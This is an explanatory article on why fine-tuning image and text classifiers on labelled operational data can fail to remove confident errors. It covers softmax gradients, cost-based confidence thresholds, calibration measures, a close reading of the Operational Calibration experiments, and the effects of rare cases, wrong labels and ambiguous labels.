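# Why fine-tuning can leave a model's confident errors in place even when all operational data is labelled

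## Confident errors, and what fine-tuning is expected to do about them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a medical scan. Most classifiers in current use are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and give a probability with every answer. The inputs collected where a classifier is in use, called its operational data, usually differ somewhat from the examples it learned from. For instance, a hospital's scanner is seldom the one that produced the training images. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Under a shift, a network makes more mistakes, and it gives some of its wrong answers a probability close to 1.

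The obvious way to fix confident errors is to fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled operational data. This often works, but in *Operational Calibration*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned three image classifiers on all the labelled operational data they had and could not raise accuracy on test images. The result is puzzling because the mathematics of training seems to favour correcting confident errors, which are the ones users most want to remove.

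### From scores to confidence

The hidden layers of a classifier turn an input into a vector of features, its representation. The output layer then computes one score per class from that vector. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

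Here z_k is the logit of class k. The model's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

A model with three classes, cat, dog and fox, computes the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a dog. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model answers "cat" with confidence 0.94. A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence is above a stated threshold, so this answer is a confident error at a threshold of 0.9. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits (105, 102 and 101 would give the same ones), and the gap of 3 between cat and dog makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of cat. The calculation doesn't test whether the photograph resembles anything in the training data.

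### What a confident error costs

The threshold is not arbitrary if one knows the stakes. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one costs u, and doing nothing gains nothing. If an answer has probability q of being right, acting on it yields on average

q − u(1 − q) = (1 + u)q − u

which is positive only when q exceeds u/(1 + u). With u = 4 the break-even point is 0.8, the example Li and colleagues use. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to errors nine times as costly as right answers are valuable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same formula to chatbots: if a false answer costs 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

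The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates that, with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An error at 0.82 also does as much damage as one at 0.99, because the user acts on both.

The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but the user has only the model's confidence. He, He and colleagues (2026) train language models to abstain by this rule in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They point out that the rule guarantees accuracy above the threshold only under the idealised assumption that confidence matches the true probability. Under distribution shift the two can differ widely. Li and colleagues took a network trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection and ran it on 3,000 test images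 from another collection, STL-10. Above a confidence of 0.9 it gave 1,314 right answers and 1,263 wrong ones. At the lower threshold of 0.8 the counts were 1,350 and 1,372, so with u = 4 a user who followed the rule would score 1,350 − 4 × 1,372 = −4,138, whereas switching the model off would score 0.

Many deployed systems accept confident answers automatically and send only doubtful ones to a person, so confident errors escape review. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe such errors in image classifiers as propagating silently. For models that interpret satellite imagery, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much deferral helps as distribution shift grows more severe. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean data, but the gain shrank to zero under severe shifts and turned negative for the most overconfident models.

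### What a training step does to an error

Ordinary training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of the existing model and usually takes smaller steps, over a smaller dataset. Otherwise the procedure is the same. For each labelled example the network computes its probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. For the dog photograph above, that is −ln 0.047, or 3.07. Had the photograph shown a cat, the loss would have been 0.07. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

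new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

On its way to the weights the gradient passes through the logits, and there it takes a very simple form. The loss equals the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j) minus the logit of the correct class. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to z_k gives back the softmax probability p_k; differentiating the remaining term gives −1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. So

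∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y is the "one-hot" label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts it in words: the gradient is the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened.

| Case | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Label | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | dog | +0.936, −0.953, +0.017 |
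| Hesitant error | 0.457, 0.374, 0.168 | dog | +0.457, −0.626, +0.168 |
| Confident right answer | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | cat | −0.064, +0.047, +0.017 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive entry lowers its logit and a negative entry raises it. The pattern in the table holds in general. If the model gives a wrong class probability c, the correct class has probability at most 1 − c, so the error pushes the wrong logit down by c and the correct one up by at least c. When c is above 0.9, both pushes are greater than 0.9, whereas a correct answer with the same confidence moves no logit by more than 0.1.

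If these gradients were applied directly to the logits with a learning rate of 1, one step would change the dog photograph's logits to 4.06, 2.95 and 0.98, and reduce the confidence in "cat" from 0.94 to 0.73. After a second step, the model would answer "dog" with probability 0.57. Since confident errors produce the largest gradients, it is natural to expect fine-tuning to correct them first.

Even in this idealised setting, one step narrows the gap between two logits by at most 2, however wide the gap is, because no entry of the gradient can exceed 1 in size. An error made with confidence 0.9999 gets only a slightly larger gradient than one made with confidence 0.94, but its logit gap is about three times as wide. A more serious complication is that training doesn't adjust the logits of one photograph directly. It changes weights that all inputs share. In the analysis in *Learning Dynamics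 of VLM Finetuning* (2025), the logit gradient sets the direction and size of the correction, while a separate term comparing two inputs determines how the correction reaches any input other than the one in the training step.

### What counts as removing an error

"Fine-tuning removed the error" can describe different results. In the best case, the model now gives the right answer. In another, the answer is still wrong, but the model's confidence in it has fallen below the threshold, so nobody acts on it. Li and colleagues use the second sense when they report eliminating high-confidence errors, since their method adjusts confidence without changing any answers.

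With u = 4, a wrong answer above the threshold loses 4, a wrong answer below it loses nothing, and a right answer above it gains 1. Turning a confident error into a confident right answer is therefore worth 5, and lowering its confidence below the threshold is worth 4 of those 5. The more harmful the errors, the larger the share of the benefit that comes from lowering confidence alone. A right answer below the threshold, like the earlier "dog" at 0.57, is worth no more to this user than a wrong one below it, because the user acts on neither.

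Fine-tuning can also correct a model's errors on the labelled inputs while the model goes on making the same kind of mistake on new ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that large networks fit their training sets easily. Such a correction helps only if the identical input comes back. A team can detect the problem only with held-out data, which are labelled examples that it keeps out of training and uses solely for measurement.

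### Measuring confidence

The most direct check is to count confident errors on held-out data, but the count depends on the confidence threshold, and a model can reach zero by never being confident. Published work often uses two broader measures.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo et al.). Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by similar confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A model that is well calibrated in one setting may be poorly calibrated in another. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to pick the likeliest continuation of a described situation from four options.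 On test questions of the same kind, its accuracy was 82% and its ECE was 1.8 percentage points. On questions designed to be harder for such models, accuracy fell to 42% and ECE rose to 11.9 points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0. Lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. Suppose a fraction w_k of the answers has confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

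Brier = Σ_k w_k (c_k − a_k)² − Σ_k w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the proof in two steps. First, the average squared difference within one group is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). Second, the average of a_k(1 − a_k) over groups is a(1 − a) minus the variance of the group accuracies.

The first part, reliability, is the squared mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, a lower value is better. The second, resolution, measures how well the confidence values separate the answers into groups that are more and less often right. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. A forecaster who always gives the same probability has zero resolution (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

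An invented example shows why the split matters. Three models give the same 100 answers, 65 of them right, and differ only in how confident they are in each answer. The user acts on answers with confidence above 0.8, with u = 4.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Errors acted on | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.318 | 35 | −75 |
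| 0.65 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.4 on 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 5 | +25 |

Lowering every confidence to 0.65 makes the calibration perfect and stops the losses, but it also makes the model useless to this user, who never acts on its answers again. ECE is zero for both this model and the previous one, while the Brier score differs because it also reflects resolution. The previous model still makes confident errors despite its perfect calibration, since one in ten answers given at a confidence of 0.9 should be wrong. An error rate well above what the stated confidence implies is a sign of trouble, as with the STL-10 images, where about half of the answers above 0.9 were wrong.

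### All the data collected, and all the inputs to come

Each of these figures is an average over some set of inputs, but users care about inputs the model has not yet received. A team that labels all its operational data still has no labels for the inputs the model will receive next month.

Statisticians measure this gap by the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example is not in the sample. A classic estimate of it is the share of examples that occur exactly once in the sample. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this estimate in a proof about language models in its supplement. The share may be modest for short typed commands, many of which recur word for word, but it is close to 1 for photographs or scans, because practically no image occurs twice. Even a fully labelled set of images therefore contains almost none of the future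 inputs, and the labels help only as far as the network generalizes from one image to others. Some facts do not allow any generalization. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, where no number of known dates helps a model predict the birthday of a person missing from its data.

The mixture of inputs can change as well. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some it cannot handle. Such requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. When their share rose to 30%, only 75% of the answers accepted under a rule set before the change were correct. Reweighting the old labels to match the new mixture brought this figure back to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. The reweighting also required knowing the new mixture exactly, which a team labelling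 last month's data does not.

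## An experiment in which fine-tuning on all the labelled data failed

Li and colleagues considered a team that receives a trained network from an outside supplier and has to use it on the team's own inputs. The supplier may withhold the original training data for privacy or commercial reasons, and new labels can be expensive to get. Labelling a medical scan, for example, can require a biopsy. Most of the paper is about a method for adjusting the network's confidence, but Li and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, and it raised accuracy on only three.

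### The six tasks

Each task takes a network trained on one dataset and applies it to a second dataset, which stands in for the operational data. Li and colleagues made part of the second dataset available for labelling and training, and kept the rest for testing.

| Task | Network | Original data → operational data | Accuracy before → after the shift | Labelled examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
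| Digits | LeNet-5 | MNIST → USPS | 96.9% → 68.0% | 900 | 900 |
| Film reviews | Recurrent network | Reviews collected in 2002 → in 2004 | 99.0% → 83.4% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 93.2% → 47.1% | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 → random crops of it | 72.0% → 63.6% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| ImageCLEF | ResNet-50 | Caltech-256 → Pascal VOC | 99.2% → 73.2% | 480 | 120 |
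| Down-sampled ImageNet | Inception-v3 | ImageNet → lower resolution | 77.5% → 45.3% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits. The film-review network classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the remaining networks identify the object in a photograph. Four of the shifts are between existing collections. Li and colleagues made the other two by cropping CIFAR-100 images at random and by lowering the resolution of images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

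### Where fine-tuning worked and where it did not

On cropped CIFAR-100, ImageCLEF and down-sampled ImageNet, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on every labelled example, and accuracy on the test images did not improve. They then tried regularization, the usual remedy for overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. They used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored ones, and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Neither these nor other forms of regularization made a difference. Li and colleagues also knew the learning rates, weight decay and number of training passes from the original training, which a real team might not.

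Fine-tuning did work on the digits, where accuracy was still rising when the 900 labelled examples ran out. It also worked on the film reviews, although the confidence-correcting method needed fewer labels to improve the network there. A review has only two possible answers, so a confidence below 0.5 in "positive" means "negative" is the better answer, and correcting the confidence can therefore change the answer as well.

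The largest gain came on STL-10, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to about 79%. It stopped rising after about 3,000 of the 5,000 labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that using the rest to recalibrate the fine-tuned network lowered the Brier score more than further fine-tuning did. Confidence can still improve when accuracy has levelled off, so a team in this position would do better to keep some labels for recalibration than to use them all for training.

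### What happened to the confident errors

These outcomes are all measures of accuracy. Li and colleagues also counted the errors with confidence above 0.9, before any repair and again after recalibration. Recalibration removed between 71% and 97% of these errors on the three tasks that fine-tuning did not improve. Li and colleagues published no such count for the fine-tuned networks. The counts before any repair were as follows.

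| Task | Test examples | Errors above 0.9 | Right answers above 0.9 | Did fine-tuning raise accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 900 | 74 | 417 | Yes |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 106 | 482 | Yes |
| STL-10 | 3,000 | 1,263 | 1,314 | Yes |
| Cropped CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 280 | 772 | No |
| ImageCLEF | 120 | 10 | 46 | No |
| Down-sampled ImageNet | 5,000 | 137 | 801 | No |

On down-sampled ImageNet, confident errors made up 137 of 5,000 answers. If fine-tuning had corrected all of them and changed nothing else, accuracy would have risen by 2.7 points. If it had also made 137 low-confidence right answers wrong, accuracy would have stayed the same. Accuracy would also have stayed the same if fine-tuning had left every answer alone and only raised or lowered the confidence of the wrong ones. The three failures therefore show that the networks were wrong about as often as before, but not that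 the confident errors remained.

On STL-10, fine-tuning corrected at least 633 of the 1,263 answers that had been wrong with high confidence, or about half. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 79%, so about 630 of the 3,000 test answers were still wrong. Even if all of those were among the original 1,263, the rest of that group must have become right. This is the paper's best evidence on what fine-tuning does to confident errors, although it comes from a dataset on which fine-tuning succeeded.

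### A possible mismatch of labels

The STL-10 result has its own weakness, because the starting accuracy of Li and colleagues' network, 47.1%, is strangely low. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) reports 71% for a different CIFAR-10 network on STL-10 without any adaptation, even though one of the ten STL-10 classes is "monkey", which a CIFAR-10 network cannot predict. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports 77% without adaptation on the nine classes that the two datasets share.

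The order of the classes may explain the difference. A program stores each class as a number, normally its position in a list. *An evaluation of pre-trained models for feature extraction in image classification* (2023) gives both lists:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | airplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |
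| STL-10 | airplane | bird | car | cat | deer | dog | horse | monkey | ship | truck |

Six of the ten positions agree. If the scoring program compared class numbers instead of names, a network that recognised a car would output 2, the label would be 3, and the answer would count as an error. A network that is 77% accurate on the shared classes would then score about 0.6 × 77% = 46%, very close to the reported 47.1%. The four mismatched classes would hold about 1,200 of the 3,000 test images, which is also close to the number of confident errors.

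Li and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two class lists, so this is a conjecture. A difference in how they resized the images could also have lowered the accuracy. If the conjecture is right, though, the network recognised the object in many of the 1,263 confident errors but gave it the wrong class number, and fine-tuning mostly taught the network a new numbering. The final accuracy of 79% would then be only modestly better than what other CIFAR-10 networks achieve on STL-10 without fine-tuning.

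Networks easily learn a new numbering of the classes. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) reversed the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, which cut a network's accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 85.9%.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) made a similar change of labels in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, a small study of repeated retraining on operational data. They trained a digit classifier on 1,000 MNIST images, ran it for three rounds, and then swapped the labels 2 and 7 in all later data. Accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. In each of the next three rounds they labelled 500 new images. Retraining on a mixture of old and new examples raised accuracy to 72.6% and then to 78.1%. When they discarded the old examples and trained only on the 1,500 new ones, accuracy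 reached 88.8%, slightly higher than before the swap. The last 500 labels may account for some of that jump, but the old examples also had labels for 2 and 7 that contradicted the new ones. Keeping the original training data can hurt accuracy when the meaning of the labels has changed, although Li and colleagues treat the lack of that data as a handicap.

### Were there too few examples per class?

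Li and colleagues attribute the three failures to the small size of the operational datasets. These datasets have few examples per class. Cropped CIFAR-100 has 5,000 examples across 100 classes, or 50 per class. Each ImageCLEF collection has 12 classes of 50 images, according to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Structured Prediction Based Selective Pseudo-Labeling* (2019), so the 480 labelled images come to 40 per class. Down-sampled ImageNet has only 5 per class. The datasets where fine-tuning worked had more examples per class, with 90 for the digits and 500 for both the film reviews and STL-10.

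Every success had at least 90 examples per class, and every failure had 50 or fewer. But this pattern comes from six tasks that differ in many other ways. For example, the three networks that did not improve were also the three largest.

Later experiments show that fine-tuning can succeed with equally few examples. Lee and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 5,000 corrupted images, again five per class, without any of the original images. Average accuracy across 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, rose from 18.2% to 50.7%. They also tested a task called Entity-30, where the classes stay the same but their members change, so that "vegetables" covers different vegetables. Fine-tuning on 50 images per class raised accuracy there from 58.6% to 79.3%. These figures are for training the whole network, although the paper's main proposal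 is to train only part of it.

The ImageNet results are less contradictory than they look. Lee and colleagues' network started at 18.2% accuracy, far below Inception-v3's initial 45.3%, and finished only about five points above Inception-v3's starting accuracy. Recovering from a near-total collapse may be much easier than improving a network that still gets almost half of its answers right. Lee and colleagues' result does, however, rule out the general explanation that five labelled images per class are too few to help when the original data are missing.

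Their results on satellite images suggest that the training recipe matters too. The task is to name the type of building or land use in images from Africa, and the fine-tuning set had 62 images, one for each class. They tried three combinations of network and optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights:

| Network | Optimizer | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning all weights |
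|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SGD | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | AdamW | 41.7% | 29.2% |
| ViT-L/14, a larger model | AdamW | 50.3% | 52.9% |

With the same number of labelled images per class, fine-tuning helped a little in two cases and did serious damage in the third. Anyone who had tried only the smaller network with AdamW would have concluded that the labels were useless. Li and colleagues report trying many remedies, but with only one network per task, so some of their failures may have been caused by the combination of network and recipe rather than by the data.

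More labels are not always better, either. *CAShift* (2025) examines how changes in normal activity make systems that detect attacks in cloud service logs unreliable. In every case, the best detector had been retrained after the change. But one of the two types, the autoencoder, tended to do worse when retrained on all the available data than on part of it, which the study tentatively attributes to overfitting. The parallel is loose because these are anomaly detectors, while Li and colleagues tested classifiers, but the result is still a reason to try several amounts of data before concluding that fine-tuning has failed.

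### Doubts about the three failed tasks

ImageCLEF may have offered little room for improvement. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) point out in *PAS* that many of its Pascal photographs contain several objects but carry only one label. For example, a network classified a photograph labelled "bottle" as "person". Some of the confident errors on this task may therefore be reasonable descriptions of the image. Diniz and colleagues also collected published results for the same shift from Caltech to Pascal. Eleven adaptation methods built on ResNet-50 scored between 70.4% and 80.5%, averaging 76.0%, and newer vision transformers reached 78% to 80%. The unadapted network of Li and colleagues already scored 73.2%. None of those methods used labels from the Pascal images, so a network that does could exceed 80%, but the slow progress suggests that the remaining errors are hard to correct.

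The ImageCLEF test set is also tiny. With 120 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 73% is

√(0.732 × 0.268 / 120) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points. A real gain of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. The two tasks with 5,000 test images have standard errors of about 0.7 points, and their results are correspondingly firmer.

A different problem with those two tasks is that their shifts are artificial. Cropping and down-sampling both discard part of the image, and training can't restore an object that a crop has mostly cut off. A team with the original training images could also crop or shrink them in the same way, which would give it 50,000 labelled examples for CIFAR-100 and more than a million for ImageNet. The failures on these tasks therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the supplier keeps the original data to itself. That assumption would matter less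 with a new hospital scanner, because nobody can easily reproduce the scanner's effect on old images.

### What a repeat would have to measure

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of these trials. The networks are now old, and a team today would more likely start from a large model pre-trained on a wide range of images, which could change the result in either direction. Some indication comes from Lee and colleagues' tests on microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, a shift that arose naturally. They fine-tuned on 100 labelled images and used another 100 to choose the settings. A vision transformer trained with SGD improved from 86.2% to 92.3%. The same architecture trained with AdamW was already at 96.2% on the new hospital's images, and fine-tuning brought it only to 96.4%. A stronger starting model has fewer errors, but labelled data may also do less to remove them.

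A repeat of the experiment would need to record the model's answer and confidence for every test image before and after fine-tuning, to distinguish the original confident errors that became right from those that only lost confidence. It would also need to count the confident right answers that remain and the new confident errors on images that the old model got right or was unsure about, since new errors could offset a fall in the old ones.

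Comparing such counts requires a large enough test set, because a count of rare events varies between samples by roughly its square root. The 10 confident errors on ImageCLEF have an uncertainty of about 3, so a fall to 5 could be chance. The 137 on down-sampled ImageNet have an uncertainty of about 12, so a fall to 100 would be hard to attribute to chance.

The repeat would also have to vary one condition at a time to find out why fine-tuning fails. It could fine-tune the same network for the same shift with 5, 50 and 500 labels per class, which would separate the effect of scarce labels from that of the task. Running each version with and without the original training data would test the assumption behind Li and colleagues' study. Using several learning rates and random seeds would help avoid blaming the data for failures caused by poor training settings. At least some of the shifts should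 come from real changes of place, equipment or time.

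## Checking whether the labelled data can correct the errors at all

Li and colleagues tried to fix their three failures by changing how they trained the model, but some errors would remain under any training procedure. The labelled data may contain too few examples of the mistake, or the input may lack the detail that separates the classes. The label may also be wrong, or be only one of several reasonable answers. A team can check for these problems before training, mostly by looking at individual errors.

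### Mistakes that hardly appear in the data

Suppose that a model for reading scans fails whenever the patient has a metal implant, and that such scans make up 1 in 1,000 inputs. A randomly drawn scan falls outside this group with probability 0.999, so 480 independent draws all miss it with probability

0.999^480 ≈ 0.62

A team with 480 labelled scans, the number of labelled images in the ImageCLEF task, would therefore probably have no example of the problem. With 5,000 scans, the chance of having none drops to 0.7%, but the team should still expect only five. It would have to label nearly 16,000 scans to be 95% sure of getting at least ten examples.

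The same arithmetic limits what a team can conclude from a sample in which it finds no case of a mistake. If the mistake has frequency p, then n draws contain no case of it with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. So a team that finds no case in n inputs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 480 inputs the limit is 0.6%, so a system handling 10,000 inputs a day could still make the mistake about 60 times a day. The gap between test size and daily use is far wider for large language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets for large language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the deployed models process billions a day.

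When there are many classes, each has few labelled errors. The 5,000 labelled images of down-sampled ImageNet should contain about as many confident errors as the test set's 137, or about one for every seven of the 1,000 classes, so most classes would have none. Even when a class has a labelled error, it may not show the confusion that needs correcting, because a network can mistake each class for any of 999 others. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent mistake of a large classifier on 20,000 ImageNet images. The 378 mistakes that remained after the review involved 481 confusions between classes. Most pairs of classes occurred only once or twice, and no pair occurred more than five times. An example of one confusion may still help correct another, depending on how the correction affects other inputs.

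Holding out data for testing makes the shortage worse. If the team with 480 scans trains on 384 and holds out 96, the chance that both parts include a patient with an implant is only about 3%. Otherwise the team either has no such scan to train on or can't tell whether the training helped. Cross-validation, which trains several models and holds out a different part of the data each time, makes better use of the labels, but it still can't use a single implant scan to both train and test the same model.

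Related inputs also have to stay on the same side of the split, or the model can score well on the test by recognising what it has already seen. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used Instagram comments and kept all those on the same post together for this reason. If the five implant scans all come from one patient, they count as one example in the split, and the formulas above are too optimistic because they assume independent draws.

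Labelling more scans at random is slow, because getting 20 examples of a 1-in-1,000 group takes about 20,000 labels. If hospital records show which patients have implants, the team can label those patients' scans directly.

### Wrong labels

Confident errors are counted by comparing the model's answers with the labels, so the count includes confident right answers whose labels are wrong. Fine-tuning on these examples does harm because it pushes the model away from right answers. It pushes hardest where the model was most confident, since those examples produce the largest gradients.

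Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common this is in ten standard datasets. They flagged examples where a model gave another class a much higher probability than the labelled one, so these examples closely resemble confident errors. Five crowd workers then chose, for each one, the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. The results for five of the other eight datasets were as follows.

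| Dataset | Flagged | Original label upheld | Model's suggestion right | Both right | Neither right | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 85 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 221 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 1,650 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,524 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 585 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

Averaged over the ten datasets, the workers rejected the original label in 51% of the flagged cases, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. For CIFAR-100, the share of wrong labels was at least 5.85%. Li and colleagues cropped images from the CIFAR-100 test set for one of their failed tasks, so about 290 of their 5,000 test labels were probably wrong. They counted 280 confident errors. The wrong labels and the confident errors may not overlap much, but some of those errors may have been correct answers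 scored against wrong labels.

These estimates are low, because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the labels wrong, twice the earlier figure. Labels can also be missing. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four datasets for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, and found large numbers of unlabelled objects. In KITTI's street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, partly because the new annotators also covered regions that the old ones had deliberately ignored. If a detector finds a pedestrian the annotator missed, the detection counts as a false alarm.

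The share of apparent confident errors that come from bad labels depends on how good the model is. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and the model confidently gives the right answer in all of those cases. If it also makes real confident errors on 27% of inputs, bad labels account for one in ten of the recorded confident errors. If it makes real confident errors on only 3% of inputs, bad labels account for half. This fits Vasudevan and colleagues' finding that, of the 676 apparent mistakes a very accurate model made at any confidence level, 298 (44%) were in fact correct or unclear, or had a faulty label. Just after a severe distribution shift, a model makes many more real errors, so the share from bad labels should be smaller at first and grow as the model improves.

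Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem if the same people labelled the training and test data. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models against the old and new ImageNet labels. The new labels are more lenient because they accept any of several objects in a picture, and three general-purpose multimodal models gained five to six points under them. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05, probably because it had learned some of the original annotators' habits, which the old labels counted as correct. Fine-tuning on operational labels can likewise raise a model's score by teaching it the labellers' habits.

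### Inputs with several defensible answers

Many images have more than one correct label, and some have none. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of the ImageNet images. Another 3.8% showed nothing on the list of classes, so a model that must pick a class will be wrong on them. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. They had lists of acceptable labels for 331 of the training copies, and the training label was acceptable for 219 of these.

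The cross-entropy loss shows what a model should do with such an input. If a fraction q of annotators choose class A and the rest choose B, and the model gives A the probability p, the average loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If a fraction q of annotators choose answer A and the model gives A probability p, the derivative of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so the loss is smallest at p = q. When 70% of annotators choose A, the best confidence is therefore 0.7, and a user with a threshold of 0.9 would not act on the answer. But most datasets keep only the majority label. The loss is then −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training raises the model's confidence in A even though 30% of annotators did not choose it.

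Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial example of this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. It has three clusters of points, two with undisputed labels and one where annotators split 70 to 30. They trained a network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides all logits by one fitted number. The expected calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, so a team that checked its work against those labels would have recorded an improvement. But the error measured against individual annotators' answers rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

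The remedy needs individual votes, but not many of them. Tao and colleagues repeated the recalibration on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 51 people. Recalibrating on majority labels left an error of 4.3% against individual annotators. Recalibrating on one randomly chosen vote per image left an error of 1.5%, as good as with all the votes, because the disagreements average out over thousands of images. Bisharat and colleagues got the same result for ratings of how severe a bullying comment is. A team that has collected only one label per input therefore loses little, as long as it doesn't discard unusual labels as noise.

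Ambiguity affects some tasks more than others. All five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of the comments that Bisharat and colleagues used. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperature scaling fitted to single labels with scaling fitted to the full spread of human answers. Using single labels worsened the Brier score by 0.003 on average for images, and by 0.079 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Part of that difference may come from the choice of data, because the sentence pairs were known to be ambiguous and Dogah fitted the single-label version on a separate validation set.

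A model's confidence is a poor guide to which inputs are ambiguous, so finding them takes more annotators. Bisharat and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments and scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the model's error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones. Some of that excess is automatic, since a three-to-two majority could easily have gone the other way.

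### Inputs that have lost the needed information

Suppose a program shrinks an image by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. A block of two black and two white pixels then becomes the same grey as a block of four grey ones. If two species of fish differ only in their fine stripes, their shrunken photographs can be identical, and any classifier must give both the same answer. If 60% of these photographs show species A, the best possible answer is "A" with confidence 0.6, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. In general, no classifier can have an error rate below

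1 − average over inputs x of max_k P(k | x)

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k given the input. More labels bring a model closer to this limit but don't move it. The right outcome for such inputs is low confidence, and only a better image would allow a better answer.

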